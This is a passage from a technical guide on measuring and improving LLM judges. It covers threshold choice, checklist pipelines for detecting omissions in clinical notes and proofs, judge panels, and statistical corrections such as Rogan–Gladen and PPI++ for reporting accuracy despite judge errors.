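The best threshold minimises this cost. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that maximising J does so only when $C_A/C_R$ equals $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Choosing a threshold by J therefore implicitly assumes a cost ratio that depends on the share of correct responses. If half of the responses are correct, the two errors count equally, but if 90% are correct, a false acceptance counts as nine times as bad as a false rejection.

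A judge can also be worse than no judge, depending on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose 90% of responses are correct, the rest are all incomplete, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Per 100 responses, the invented judge wrongly rejects 7.2 and wrongly accepts 7, for a total of 14.2 errors, while accepting everything would produce only 10. At its current threshold, the judge is better than accepting everything only when a false acceptance is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a false rejection. Above about 12 times, rejecting everything would be better still.

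Moving the threshold doesn't help much here, because weak separation pushes the best threshold to an extreme. With equal spreads, the best criterion is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_A}{\pi\,C_R}$$

which is the formula in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* with costs added. In the same example, $c^{*}$ for incomplete responses is −2.5, and the judge should accept 98% of them. If all the flaws were wrong steps, $c^{*}$ would be −0.8, and the judge would accept 99% of correct responses and only 27% of flawed ones.

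The right threshold also depends on the judge's purpose. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes a cut-off for estimating how common a condition is. It produces about as many false positives as false negatives, so they cancel out in the total, but it is not meant for diagnosing individuals. A judge used only to estimate a model's average accuracy could use such a threshold even though many of its individual verdicts would be wrong.

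### Choosing what to do

A tester can work through the diagnosis in this order:

1. Write down the lowest acceptable sensitivity and the highest acceptable false acceptance rate for each failure mode, based on the costs.
2. Get a score for every development response and check that the scores aren't mostly ties.
3. For each failure mode, compare the flawed responses with the same set of correct ones. Calculate the AUC, the current J and the highest J on the curve, with intervals that resample whole problems.
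4. Look for one threshold that meets the requirements for every failure mode that matters.
5. Confirm the chosen threshold on test responses that played no part in choosing it.

The last step matters because random scores would typically give a highest J of about 0.09 with 100 correct and 100 flawed responses.

Testers should look at the curve as well as the AUC. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for finding wrong answers to school mathematics problems. For one model, the scores did not clearly differ in AUC. But when a reviewer could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, using one score found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than using the other. A tester who can use only a narrow range of thresholds should compare judges in that range.

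Suppose the invented judge must accept at least 80% of correct responses and no more than 30% of any kind of flawed one. With equal spreads, that requires an AUC of about 0.83. If the tester had measured the AUCs from 100 scores of each kind, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Flaw | AUC | 95% interval | Accepted at a sensitivity of 0.80 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 2% | Keep the judge |
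| Overconfident | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 25% | Move the threshold, after labelling more responses |
| Incomplete | 0.73 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 48% | Rebuild the judge, or stop using it for completeness |

For overconfident responses, a stricter threshold would probably be enough, but the interval includes values below 0.83. Labelling more responses would settle the question with little effort. It is unlikely to change the decision for incomplete responses, where even the upper end of the interval is too low.

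A single score has one threshold, so making the judge strict enough to catch overconfidence lowers its sensitivity from 0.92 to 0.80 for every use. Separate scores for validity, completeness and confidence would let the tester set each threshold independently, but the judge could then reject a correct response on any of the three.

The judge's reasons for accepting incomplete responses can help show how to fix it. If it identifies the gaps but applies a more lenient standard than the labellers, defining more clearly which gaps count may be enough. If it rarely identifies them, the better options are a stronger model, longer reasoning, or a design that first lists what the response must contain and then checks each item.

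If none of these works or is worth doing, the tester can use the judge only to find wrong steps, not to check completeness. The judge's acceptance then means only that it found no wrong step, and an expert has to check separately for missing content.

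## Rebuilding a judge that cannot separate complete from incomplete

When correct and incomplete responses get similar scores, rewording the question mostly makes the judge stricter or more lenient toward both. The judge needs a different task or new information.

### Listing what must be there

An omission leaves no text to examine, so Fox and colleagues listed the facts in the consultation transcript and had the judge look for each one in the note. They tested two versions of this method on their clinical notes.

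The first is a pipeline of separate model calls:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 remain.
3. The judge reads the note and marks each numbered fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the severity grades, because they might influence how hard it looks.
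4. A further call looks again for the facts marked absent. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the passage that states the fact, and software checks that the quotation is really in the note.
5. The pipeline rejects the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The second version is a single prompt written by GEPA, the program that rewrites prompts based on a judge's mistakes. This "evolved prompt" instructs the judge to mentally list the important facts, check that the note contains them, check the note's statements against the transcript, and give a score from 0 to 10. The judge can use up to 12,000 tokens to reason and answer. It runs three times and rejects the note if at least two scores are below 10.

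| Judge | Notes with an omission rejected | Correct notes rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary design (score, eight runs) | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.02 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.22 |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.31 |

Both versions are clearly better than the ordinary judge, but they still accept most notes with an omission. The pipeline's J is about the same as the invented judge's on incomplete responses. Both versions did better when the missing fact was critical, with the pipeline rejecting 39.7% of those notes and the evolved prompt rejecting 58.9%.

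The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note, mostly for grading severity, and a call with the evolved prompt costs about $0.05. The table's figures for the evolved prompt require three calls. Single calls rejected slightly more of the notes with an omission (38.6% to 41.0%) but also up to 9.8% of the correct ones. The pipeline's advantage is that it identifies the missing fact when it rejects a note, so a clinician can check the rejection without rereading the whole note.

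The rule for combining the 38 verdicts into a final decision matters as much as the list. Averaging them works poorly because one missing fact hardly changes the average. Correct notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929. On a subset of 47 consultations, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions and rejected 2.1% of the correct notes. With the same verdicts, rejecting any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions and still rejected 2.1% of the correct notes. Also rejecting notes that lacked supporting facts caught 59.0% of the omissions on the full set, but it rejected 35.7% of the correct notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

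### Why the list works, and where it fails

To test which part of the method helps, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score. Paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline that gave a separate present-or-absent verdict for each fact reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. This split is approximate because the 0.634 comes from one run, and three runs of the judge without the list ranged from 0.508 to 0.603.

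Dividing the task into general criteria is not enough. A judge that scored several broad qualities of the note reached only 0.568 on the full set of pairs. A judge that wrote and answered a checklist of about 25 items reached 0.647, and a simple recipe that checked about 62 facts reached 0.817. But the recipe rejected any note that didn't fully cover its list, including 98.7% of the correct notes.

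Like the procedure that built the test, the pipeline lists facts from the transcript. The same model wrote both lists, so the pipeline may have done well partly because its list matched the answer key. Fox and colleagues reply that the simple recipe used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, yet it scored 0.801 on the 47 consultations, at the top of the pipeline's range of 0.771 to 0.801. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which judge gave which verdict. The physician sided with the pipeline on all ten.

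The recipe's result is good evidence that shared prompts and models don't explain the improvement. It doesn't rule out broader circularity, because every omission in the test is a fact from the transcript, and these lists contain such facts. The physician's verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the physician was the paper's lead author and the sample was small. Real notes written by commercial products provide some support. The pipeline rejected 45 notes in which a separate audit had verified an omission, and in 34 of them it identified the same missing fact as the audit. The count of 34 is approximate because the team matched the facts by their wording.

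Both versions fail when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline rejected none and the evolved prompt rejected four, about the rate at which it rejects correct notes. The pipeline's result is unsurprising because it checks only whether the fact appears anywhere in the note. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

A list of required facts also works poorly for finding wrong facts, because adding an invented symptom doesn't remove any required fact. The pipeline's average score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on added or altered facts, compared with 0.939 for the best ordinary judge. A team that uses the pipeline therefore needs another judge for wrong content. The evolved prompt checks for both missing and wrong facts and scored 0.978.

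### Checking a proof for a missing case

The same method can be applied to the earlier proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6, in the version that leaves out remainder 2:

| Required item | Verdict | Evidence in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| n³ − n is always even | Present | One of two consecutive numbers is even |
| It is a multiple of 3 if n leaves remainder 0 | Present | n is a multiple of 3 |
| It is a multiple of 3 if n leaves remainder 1 | Present | n − 1 is a multiple of 3 |
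| It is a multiple of 3 if n leaves remainder 2 | Absent | None |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 gives divisibility by 6 | Present | Final sentence |
| The conclusion covers every whole number | Absent | Claims only remainders 0 and 1 |

The judge rejects a proof when a required item is missing. Each item should require an argument, not just a mention. Otherwise, a proof that lists three cases but proves only two could pass.

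Lists are harder to write for proofs than for clinical notes. A transcript contains the facts that belong in the note, but a problem statement doesn't list the cases a proof will need. If the model omits remainder 2 from the list, the judge will probably accept a proof that skips that case. Having the model write the list before it sees the response at least prevents gaps in the response from influencing the list.

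The list can also be too specific. Another valid proof uses induction and the identity

$$(n+1)^3 - (n+1) = (n^3 - n) + 3n(n+1)$$

The last term is a multiple of 6 because n(n + 1) is even, so if n³ − n is divisible by 6, the next value is too. This proof never mentions remainders, so a judge that followed the table literally would reject it. A better list would require "a multiple of 3 for every n" and let the judge work out which cases the chosen method needs. That is fairer to unusual proofs, but the judge could overlook a case when working them out.

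### Reference solutions and marking schemes

A reference solution or marking scheme can supply much of the list. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 model-written competition proofs out of seven, then varied what the judge received. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, ran a similar comparison on olympiad solutions with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The table gives the average difference from the human score, in points:

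| Judge receives | o3 (Ma) | DeepSeek-R1 (Ma) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (RefGrader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 2.84 | 2.32 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 2.74 | 2.27 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.30 | not tested |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.49 |

The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution. This fits the results on clinical notes, because a marking scheme lists what a proof must establish, while a judge with only a reference solution has to work that out. When it had neither, o3 scored the weakest proofs 1.7 points too high on average.

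Some of the improvement may come from the judge imitating the graders. The experts in Ma and colleagues' study used the same schemes as the judge, although they could depart from them. When the researchers had the same model write a new scheme from the same prompt, the judge's accuracy fell. A marking scheme from another source would therefore probably help less than the table shows.

A judge that only accepts or rejects may also benefit less from extra material. RefGrader found that even a judge without it separated complete solutions from incomplete ones fairly well, and that the material mainly improved the judge's scores for partial progress. This may also explain why reference solutions and marking schemes helped so little in the study by Ospanov and colleagues, where the flawed solutions were edited versions of complete ones.

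Both teams tried to allow for valid solutions that use a different method. RefGrader starts with many reference solutions from an online forum, groups similar ones, and grades each proof against the closest group. This can work only if someone has already posted a similar solution. Ma and colleagues instead told the judge to give the same credit for equivalent steps in another method, and compared this with an instruction to follow the scheme strictly.

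The flexible instruction was better for o3, which scored proofs 0.3 points too low on average under the strict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had smaller errors with the strict instruction, but this seems to be largely because it lowered scores that had been too generous. All three models ranked proofs of the same problem slightly less well under the strict instruction. These averages don't show how often a judge rejected a valid alternative, so a tester would need to measure that on correct responses that use unusual methods.

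### More room to reason

GEPA's search left judges no room to reason, so they couldn't build the inventory that the evolved prompt described. On the 47 consultations, the prompt's paired discrimination was 0.546, and it rose to 0.669 when judges had room to reason and the wording stayed the same. The best threshold had previously caught 10.3% of the omissions while rejecting 9.6% of the correct notes. With reasoning, the evolved prompt caught 32.1% of the omissions and rejected 2.1% of the correct notes.

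This doesn't show that the inventory was responsible, because a plain prompt for a score on accuracy and completeness did just as well (0.670) when the judge had the same room to reason. The evolved prompt's advantage was that the judge gave nearly every correct note exactly 10, which made "reject anything below 10" a usable rule. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain prompt would allow a similar rule.

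Reasoning also didn't replace the separate verdicts. An ordinary judge with both the list of facts and room to reason reached 0.699, below the simpler pipeline's 0.786, and cost about three times as much per note as the pipeline's checking step. For a judge that answers immediately, the easiest first change is to let it reason. If that isn't enough, the per-item check is the better next step.

### Combining judges

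A panel of judges can catch more flaws if a few rejections are enough to overrule the rest. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, a majority vote of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto an acceptance, the panel rejected 30.9% of it and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

The veto's J is 0.26, lower than the 0.37 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge on the panel, achieves alone. The panel wrongly rejects much less valid feedback than Gemini does, so it could be the better choice where such errors are serious. But setting the veto at four votes required labelled data, and lowering that number is another way of moving a threshold. About a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges, so even a single-vote veto could not have caught more than about three quarters of it.

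Voting works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a formula that allows for correlated errors. It assumes that the chance of a correct verdict varies between responses according to a beta distribution with parameters

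$$\alpha = p\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right) \qquad \beta = (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right)$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy of one judge and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' errors. With $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.7$, a majority vote of five judges is right only 71% of the time.

Real correlations can be that high or higher. When Yang and colleagues ran the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Their smallest Qwen3 judge scored 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Because this judge was worse than guessing, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43. The results from all the single-model juries are better evidence. For these juries on LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage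 points, compared with 0.8 for the formula that included correlation.

Juries that mixed models from different companies also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Repeated runs can still reduce random noise. Ma and colleagues reduced o3's average error from 0.98 to 0.93 points by taking the median of five runs. But if the judge misses the same gap every time, more runs add cost without correcting the error.

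### Handing over to a proof checker or an expert

A formal proof checker such as Lean won't accept a proof with a missing case, as long as the formal statement includes every case. Automatic translation into formal language is brittle, as Ma and colleagues note, so a checker is most practical when the problem is already formal or when an error would be serious enough to justify having an expert check the translation.

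Otherwise, an expert has to read the responses, and the judge can reduce how many. Nie and colleagues set a limit on the share of correct solutions the judge may reject, then try to reject as many flawed ones as possible. They call this one-sided verification. It suits research problems, where correct solutions are rare and losing one may mean losing a discovery. If a share $\pi$ of solutions is correct, and the judge has sensitivity $S$ and false acceptance rate $F$, the expert reads on average

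$$1 + \frac{(1-\pi)F}{\pi S}$$

solutions for each correct one found. Suppose 5% of solutions are correct and the rest are incomplete. An expert without a judge would read 20 for each correct one. With the invented judge, the expert would read 15.5 and lose 8% of the correct solutions. If a rebuilt judge halved the false acceptance rate to 0.35 without losing sensitivity, the number would fall to 8.2.

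To reject more flawed solutions, Nie and colleagues separate finding a possible error from checking it. One model divides the solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors at each level. Another considers one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if it is confident enough in any one of them. Here are the shares of flawed solutions rejected by GPT-OSS-120B when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones:

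| Test set | Voting | Separate finding and checking | With a specially trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Without the specially trained checker, the system cut the number of flawed solutions experts had to read by an average of 46% across the three tests, compared with voting. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. It helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a major area of pure mathematics, and experts confirmed the proofs.

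The percentages may be optimistic for new problems, because the 5% limit applies to the test solutions themselves and the comparison does not address how to choose the threshold in advance. Hard2Verify has only about 40 valid solutions, so the limit allows just one or two wrongful rejections. The results also don't separate omissions from other flaws, and a search through a solution's text could still overlook a missing case because it isn't in the text. One remedy would be to list what a solution must contain, treat each absent item as a suspected error, and have the checker assess it.

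### Testing the rebuilt judge on new data

A redesign involves many choices, and some will look good by luck, so Fox and colleagues split their consultations into 45 for GEPA to learn from, 20 for choosing which prompts to keep, and 47 for a final test. They first used GEPA to improve the instructions for checking each fact. The winning prompt grew from 564 to 3,183 characters and contained sensible advice, such as to preserve a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis.

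This prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations but lost 2.3 points on the 47 new ones, with a 95% interval from a 7.4-point loss to a 2.7-point gain. The first result was already weak evidence. The new prompt did better than the original on eight pairs and worse on three, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 23% of the time.

The same thing happened when GEPA rewrote the prompt for an ordinary judge. A gain of 7.3 points shrank to 0.4 on the new consultations. Three runs of the unchanged judge on those consultations had ranged from 0.531 to 0.649, so a difference of 0.4 points is far too small to distinguish from noise. The team kept neither new prompt. It had measured both original prompts on the final set before starting the search, and had decided to keep a new prompt only if it did better there.

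The team tested the rules for the two successful detectors less strictly. It devised the pipeline's rejection rule after seeing the pipeline's verdicts on the 47 consultations. The rule held up on the other consultations, where it caught 27.8% of the omissions. The team also chose the evolved prompt's cut-off of 10 from the prompt's first run on the 47. On the full set, which includes those 47, the share of correct notes the prompt rejected rose from 2.1% to 6.2%.

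Neither rule worked well on 261 real notes from commercial products. The pipeline rejected 22.4% of the notes in which the separate audit had found no problem, and the evolved prompt rejected 44.2%. Some of these notes may have had omissions that the audit missed, but a clinic could hardly use a judge that rejected so many. The evolved prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and rejected 5.2% of the others when its threshold was reset using the same notes. The new threshold would need testing on other notes.

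## Correcting reported scores for the judge's errors

Even a rebuilt judge makes errors, but a tester who knows how often it makes them can still estimate what share of a model's responses is correct.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a share $\theta$ of the responses is correct, a judge with sensitivity $S$ and false acceptance rate $F$ accepts a share

$$p = S\theta + F(1-\theta) = F + J\theta$$

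Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - F}{J} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges.

Suppose the invented judge, with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.59, accepts 700 of 1,000 new responses. The corrected share is (0.70 + 0.59 − 1)/0.51, or about 0.57.

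The correction changes the average but not the individual verdicts. By this estimate, about 523 of the 700 accepted responses are correct and 177 are flawed, but the formula doesn't show which ones are flawed. The correction therefore doesn't help a team that uses the judge to filter responses or to reward a model in training.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge accepted only 30% of the responses, the corrected share would be −0.22. Testers usually replace a negative result with 0, but it also suggests that the error rates are imprecise or don't apply to these responses. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The formula also fails when a judge never objects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged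 nothing in one batch of conversations, so the correction found no defects, although people had confirmed 23.

### How precise the corrected share is

The corrected share is uncertain because the tester has estimated the acceptance rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. With $n$ judged responses, $m_1$ labelled correct ones and $m_0$ labelled flawed ones, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{S(1-S)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_0}\right]$$

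In the example, $n$ is 1,000, $m_1$ is 100 and $m_0$ is 300. The terms in brackets are 0.00021, 0.00024 and 0.00015, and dividing their sum by $J^2$ gives 0.0023. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.048, so the result is 0.57 ± 0.09. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 0.70 ± 0.03, a narrower interval centered on the wrong number.

Dividing by $J^2$ makes the correction very imprecise for a weak judge. Suppose all the flawed responses are incomplete, so that the specificity, measured on 100 labels, is 0.30 and $J$ is 0.22. If the judge accepts 80% of 1,000 responses, the corrected share is 0.45 ± 0.27. Judging more responses would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. Even with an unlimited number of responses, the margin would be 0.25.

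*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) encountered this problem with 48 calibration responses for each of two test conditions. The correction reduced the measured difference between the conditions from 0.113 to 0.032, but the interval included zero, so the paper does not use the corrected figure as a headline result.

The simple formula is unreliable when there are few labels or the rates are near 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection to each group of labelled responses, add about two of each to the judged responses, and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the first example, this changes the interval from 0.47–0.66 to 0.48–0.67. In their simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw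 acceptance rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true share.

When several responses belong to one problem, resampling is safer than either formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments on 82 papers were similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, it resampled whole papers, drew new values of sensitivity and specificity from their likely ranges, and reapplied the correction.

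The variance formula also shows how to divide a labelling budget. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, the best ratio of correct to flawed labels is

$$m_1 : m_0 = \theta\sqrt{S(1-S)} : (1-\theta)\sqrt{F(1-F)}$$

For the first example, that means about 170 correct and 230 flawed responses out of 400. Compared with the existing split of 100 and 300, this narrows the uncertainty only slightly, from ± 9.4 points to ± 9.0. Lee and colleagues give a similar rule, based on a pilot of perhaps 10 labels of each kind, but they derived it for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. An expert has to label a response to learn which group it belongs to, so reaching an exact ratio can mean labelling more responses than the tester needs.

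Removing bias doesn't always improve a ranking, because the correction adds noise. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, using 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the correct order, while the corrected scores did so 37% of the time. But with GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the correct order 86% of the time and the corrected scores only 46%. When 40% of the data was used for calibration instead of 10%, correction improved GPT-4.1's results, with the corrected scores giving the correct order 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the raw scores.

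### When the flaws are different from those in the calibration set

The invented judge's specificity of 0.59 applies only when the three kinds of flaw are equally common. Here is what happens if half of the new responses are correct but the mix of flaws changes:

| Flaws among the new responses | Share accepted | Corrected share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
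| 80% incomplete, 10% each of the others | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 80% wrong steps, 10% each of the others | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the interval for 1,000 responses would be about 0.60 to 0.79, so the report would present a wrong result with confidence. In the last row, the raw acceptance rate is much closer to the truth than the corrected share.

If $S_0$, $F_0$ and $J_0$ are the rates in the calibration set, and $S$ and $F$ are those on the new responses, the error is

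$$\frac{\theta\,(S - S_0) + (1-\theta)(F - F_0)}{J_0}$$

For the second row, $F$ is 0.61 instead of 0.41, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20/0.51, or about 0.20. More labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Lee and colleagues state that the correction stays unbiased when the calibration and test data differ, by which they mean that the share of correct responses differs. The correction worked throughout their simulation, where half of the test responses were correct and the share in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. This result assumes that the judge accepts correct responses at the same rate in both sets, and that it also accepts flawed responses at the same rate in both. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that testers use the same judge and prompt for both sets. But the judge and prompt are also the same in all three rows of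 the table, and the false acceptance rate still changes. They acknowledge that differences in response length, style or type of prompt could break the assumption.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proves a more general version for agents, whose work may be easier or harder for the judge to assess. The bias depends on whether the new cases are concentrated where the judge is unusually good or bad. A majority vote over several runs can increase or reduce the bias, so it isn't a dependable solution.

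A tester who knows the new mix can use it to weight the separate specificities, as in the earlier section on error rates. For the second row, this gives a weighted specificity of 0.39 and a corrected share of 0.50 ± 0.17 (treating the mix as known).

### Correcting for several failure modes at once

If the judge names the flaw when it rejects a response, its verdicts can also be used to estimate the mix. Suppose the invented judge classifies the 400 test responses like this:

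| Judge's verdict | Correct | Wrong step | Incomplete | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 92 | 8 | 70 | 45 |
| Reject: wrong step | 4 | 84 | 8 | 10 |
| Reject: incomplete | 2 | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| Reject: overconfident | 2 | 4 | 4 | 40 |

Each column divided by 100 gives the chances of each verdict for one kind of response. Together they form a matrix $M$. If $\boldsymbol\theta$ lists the true shares of the four kinds and $\mathbf{p}$ lists the shares of the four verdicts, then

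$$\mathbf{p} = M\boldsymbol\theta \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{\boldsymbol\theta} = M^{-1}\mathbf{p}$$

If new responses were 50% correct, 5% wrong step, 40% incomplete and 5% overconfident, the judge would accept 76.7% and label 9.9% wrong step, 8.7% incomplete and 4.8% overconfident. Inverting the judge's confusion matrix recovers the true shares from these verdicts, and the tester doesn't need to know the mix in advance. With only two categories, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

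Correcting the scores makes them less precise. With 100 labels per kind and 1,000 judged responses, the estimated share of correct responses is 0.50 ± 0.22. The judge labels only 18% of incomplete responses "incomplete", so the calculation must amplify a weak signal. Lee and colleagues simulated the method with six categories of paper review and found that it reduced the judge's bias towards the middle categories, but the estimates for those categories varied about 3.5 to 5 times as much as the raw ones. They suggest merging rare categories when labels are scarce.

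The method also can't correct for changes within a category, such as a shift in what the incomplete responses leave out.

### Prediction-powered inference

The most direct way to avoid a mismatch is to label a random sample of the responses under evaluation, because that sample automatically has the right mix. The labels alone also give an estimate of the share of responses that are correct, so the remaining question is how much the judge's verdicts on the other responses can improve that estimate.

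Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining the two. In the version known as PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of labelled responses that the expert calls correct, and the two values of $p$ are the judge's acceptance rates on the unlabelled and labelled responses. If the judge accepts a smaller share of the unlabelled responses than of the labelled ones, the unlabelled responses are probably a little worse, so the formula lowers the estimate.

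The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. Suppose an expert finds 50% of 200 responses correct, and the invented judge accepts 68% of those 200 and 66% of another 1,000. The best $\lambda$ is then about 0.48, so the estimate is 0.50 + 0.48 × (0.66 − 0.68), or 0.49. As J approaches 0, so does $\lambda$, and the estimate comes to depend only on the expert's labels. The older version of the method fixes $\lambda$ at 1, which can make the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge.

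These are the approximate 95% margins of error with 200 random labels and 1,000 other judged responses, when half are correct:

| Flaws among the responses | J | Expert's labels alone | PPI++ | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong steps | 0.84 | ± 6.9 points | ± 4.4 | ± 5.8 |
| Equal thirds | 0.51 | ± 6.9 points | ± 6.0 | ± 12.2 |
| All incomplete | 0.22 | ± 6.9 points | ± 6.7 | ± 26.2 |

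Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though they also provide direct evidence of the share of correct responses.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ordering holds generally for large samples. With accept-or-reject verdicts, no method is more precise than PPI++ with the best $\lambda$. Maximum likelihood, which estimates the correct share and both error rates together, is equally precise. The older version of prediction-powered inference is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is even less so. In simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. For judges that give scores instead of verdicts, a single $\lambda$ may not give the best precision, and Chen and colleagues get narrower intervals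 by estimating the average true outcome for each score.

They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison between two models had 414 to 494 votes, and the researchers treated a random 10% as labelled. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give a width of about 0.25, so these judges seem to have added nothing useful. With so few labels, estimating $\lambda$ also adds some noise.

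When labels are very scarce, a tester can limit the judge's error rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* does this with maximum likelihood, taking the limits from the labelled responses. The limits can introduce some bias but reduce the variance. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods, and up to about 30% lower when it grouped responses by the judge's confidence.

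All the methods in this part assume that the labelled responses are a random sample of the responses being evaluated. A test set that deliberately includes extra examples of rare flaws doesn't meet this condition unless the tester adjusts for how it was sampled.

### When calibrating a judge saves labels

Rogan–Gladen rarely saves expert time unless the tester reuses the labels. In the weak-judge example, a tester would need about 4,400 calibration labels to estimate the share of correct responses to within 5 points, even with the best split and unlimited judged responses. Labelling about 380 random responses would give the same precision.

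*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* made this comparison for eight models judging each other's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. Calibrating the judge needed fewer labels than checking answers directly for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and answering model, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct check. The comparison ignores the effort of finding enough correct and flawed responses, so it makes calibration look more efficient than it is.

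Lee and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before calibrating the judge can save any labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to save labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, a calibration set labeled for one model could be used to correct the scores of all later models without further labeling.

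### A comparison that came out backwards

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether this reuse is safe. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning on MMLU-Pro questions, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions formed the calibration set and the rest formed the test set.

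In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. The table shows the estimated lead under each method, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
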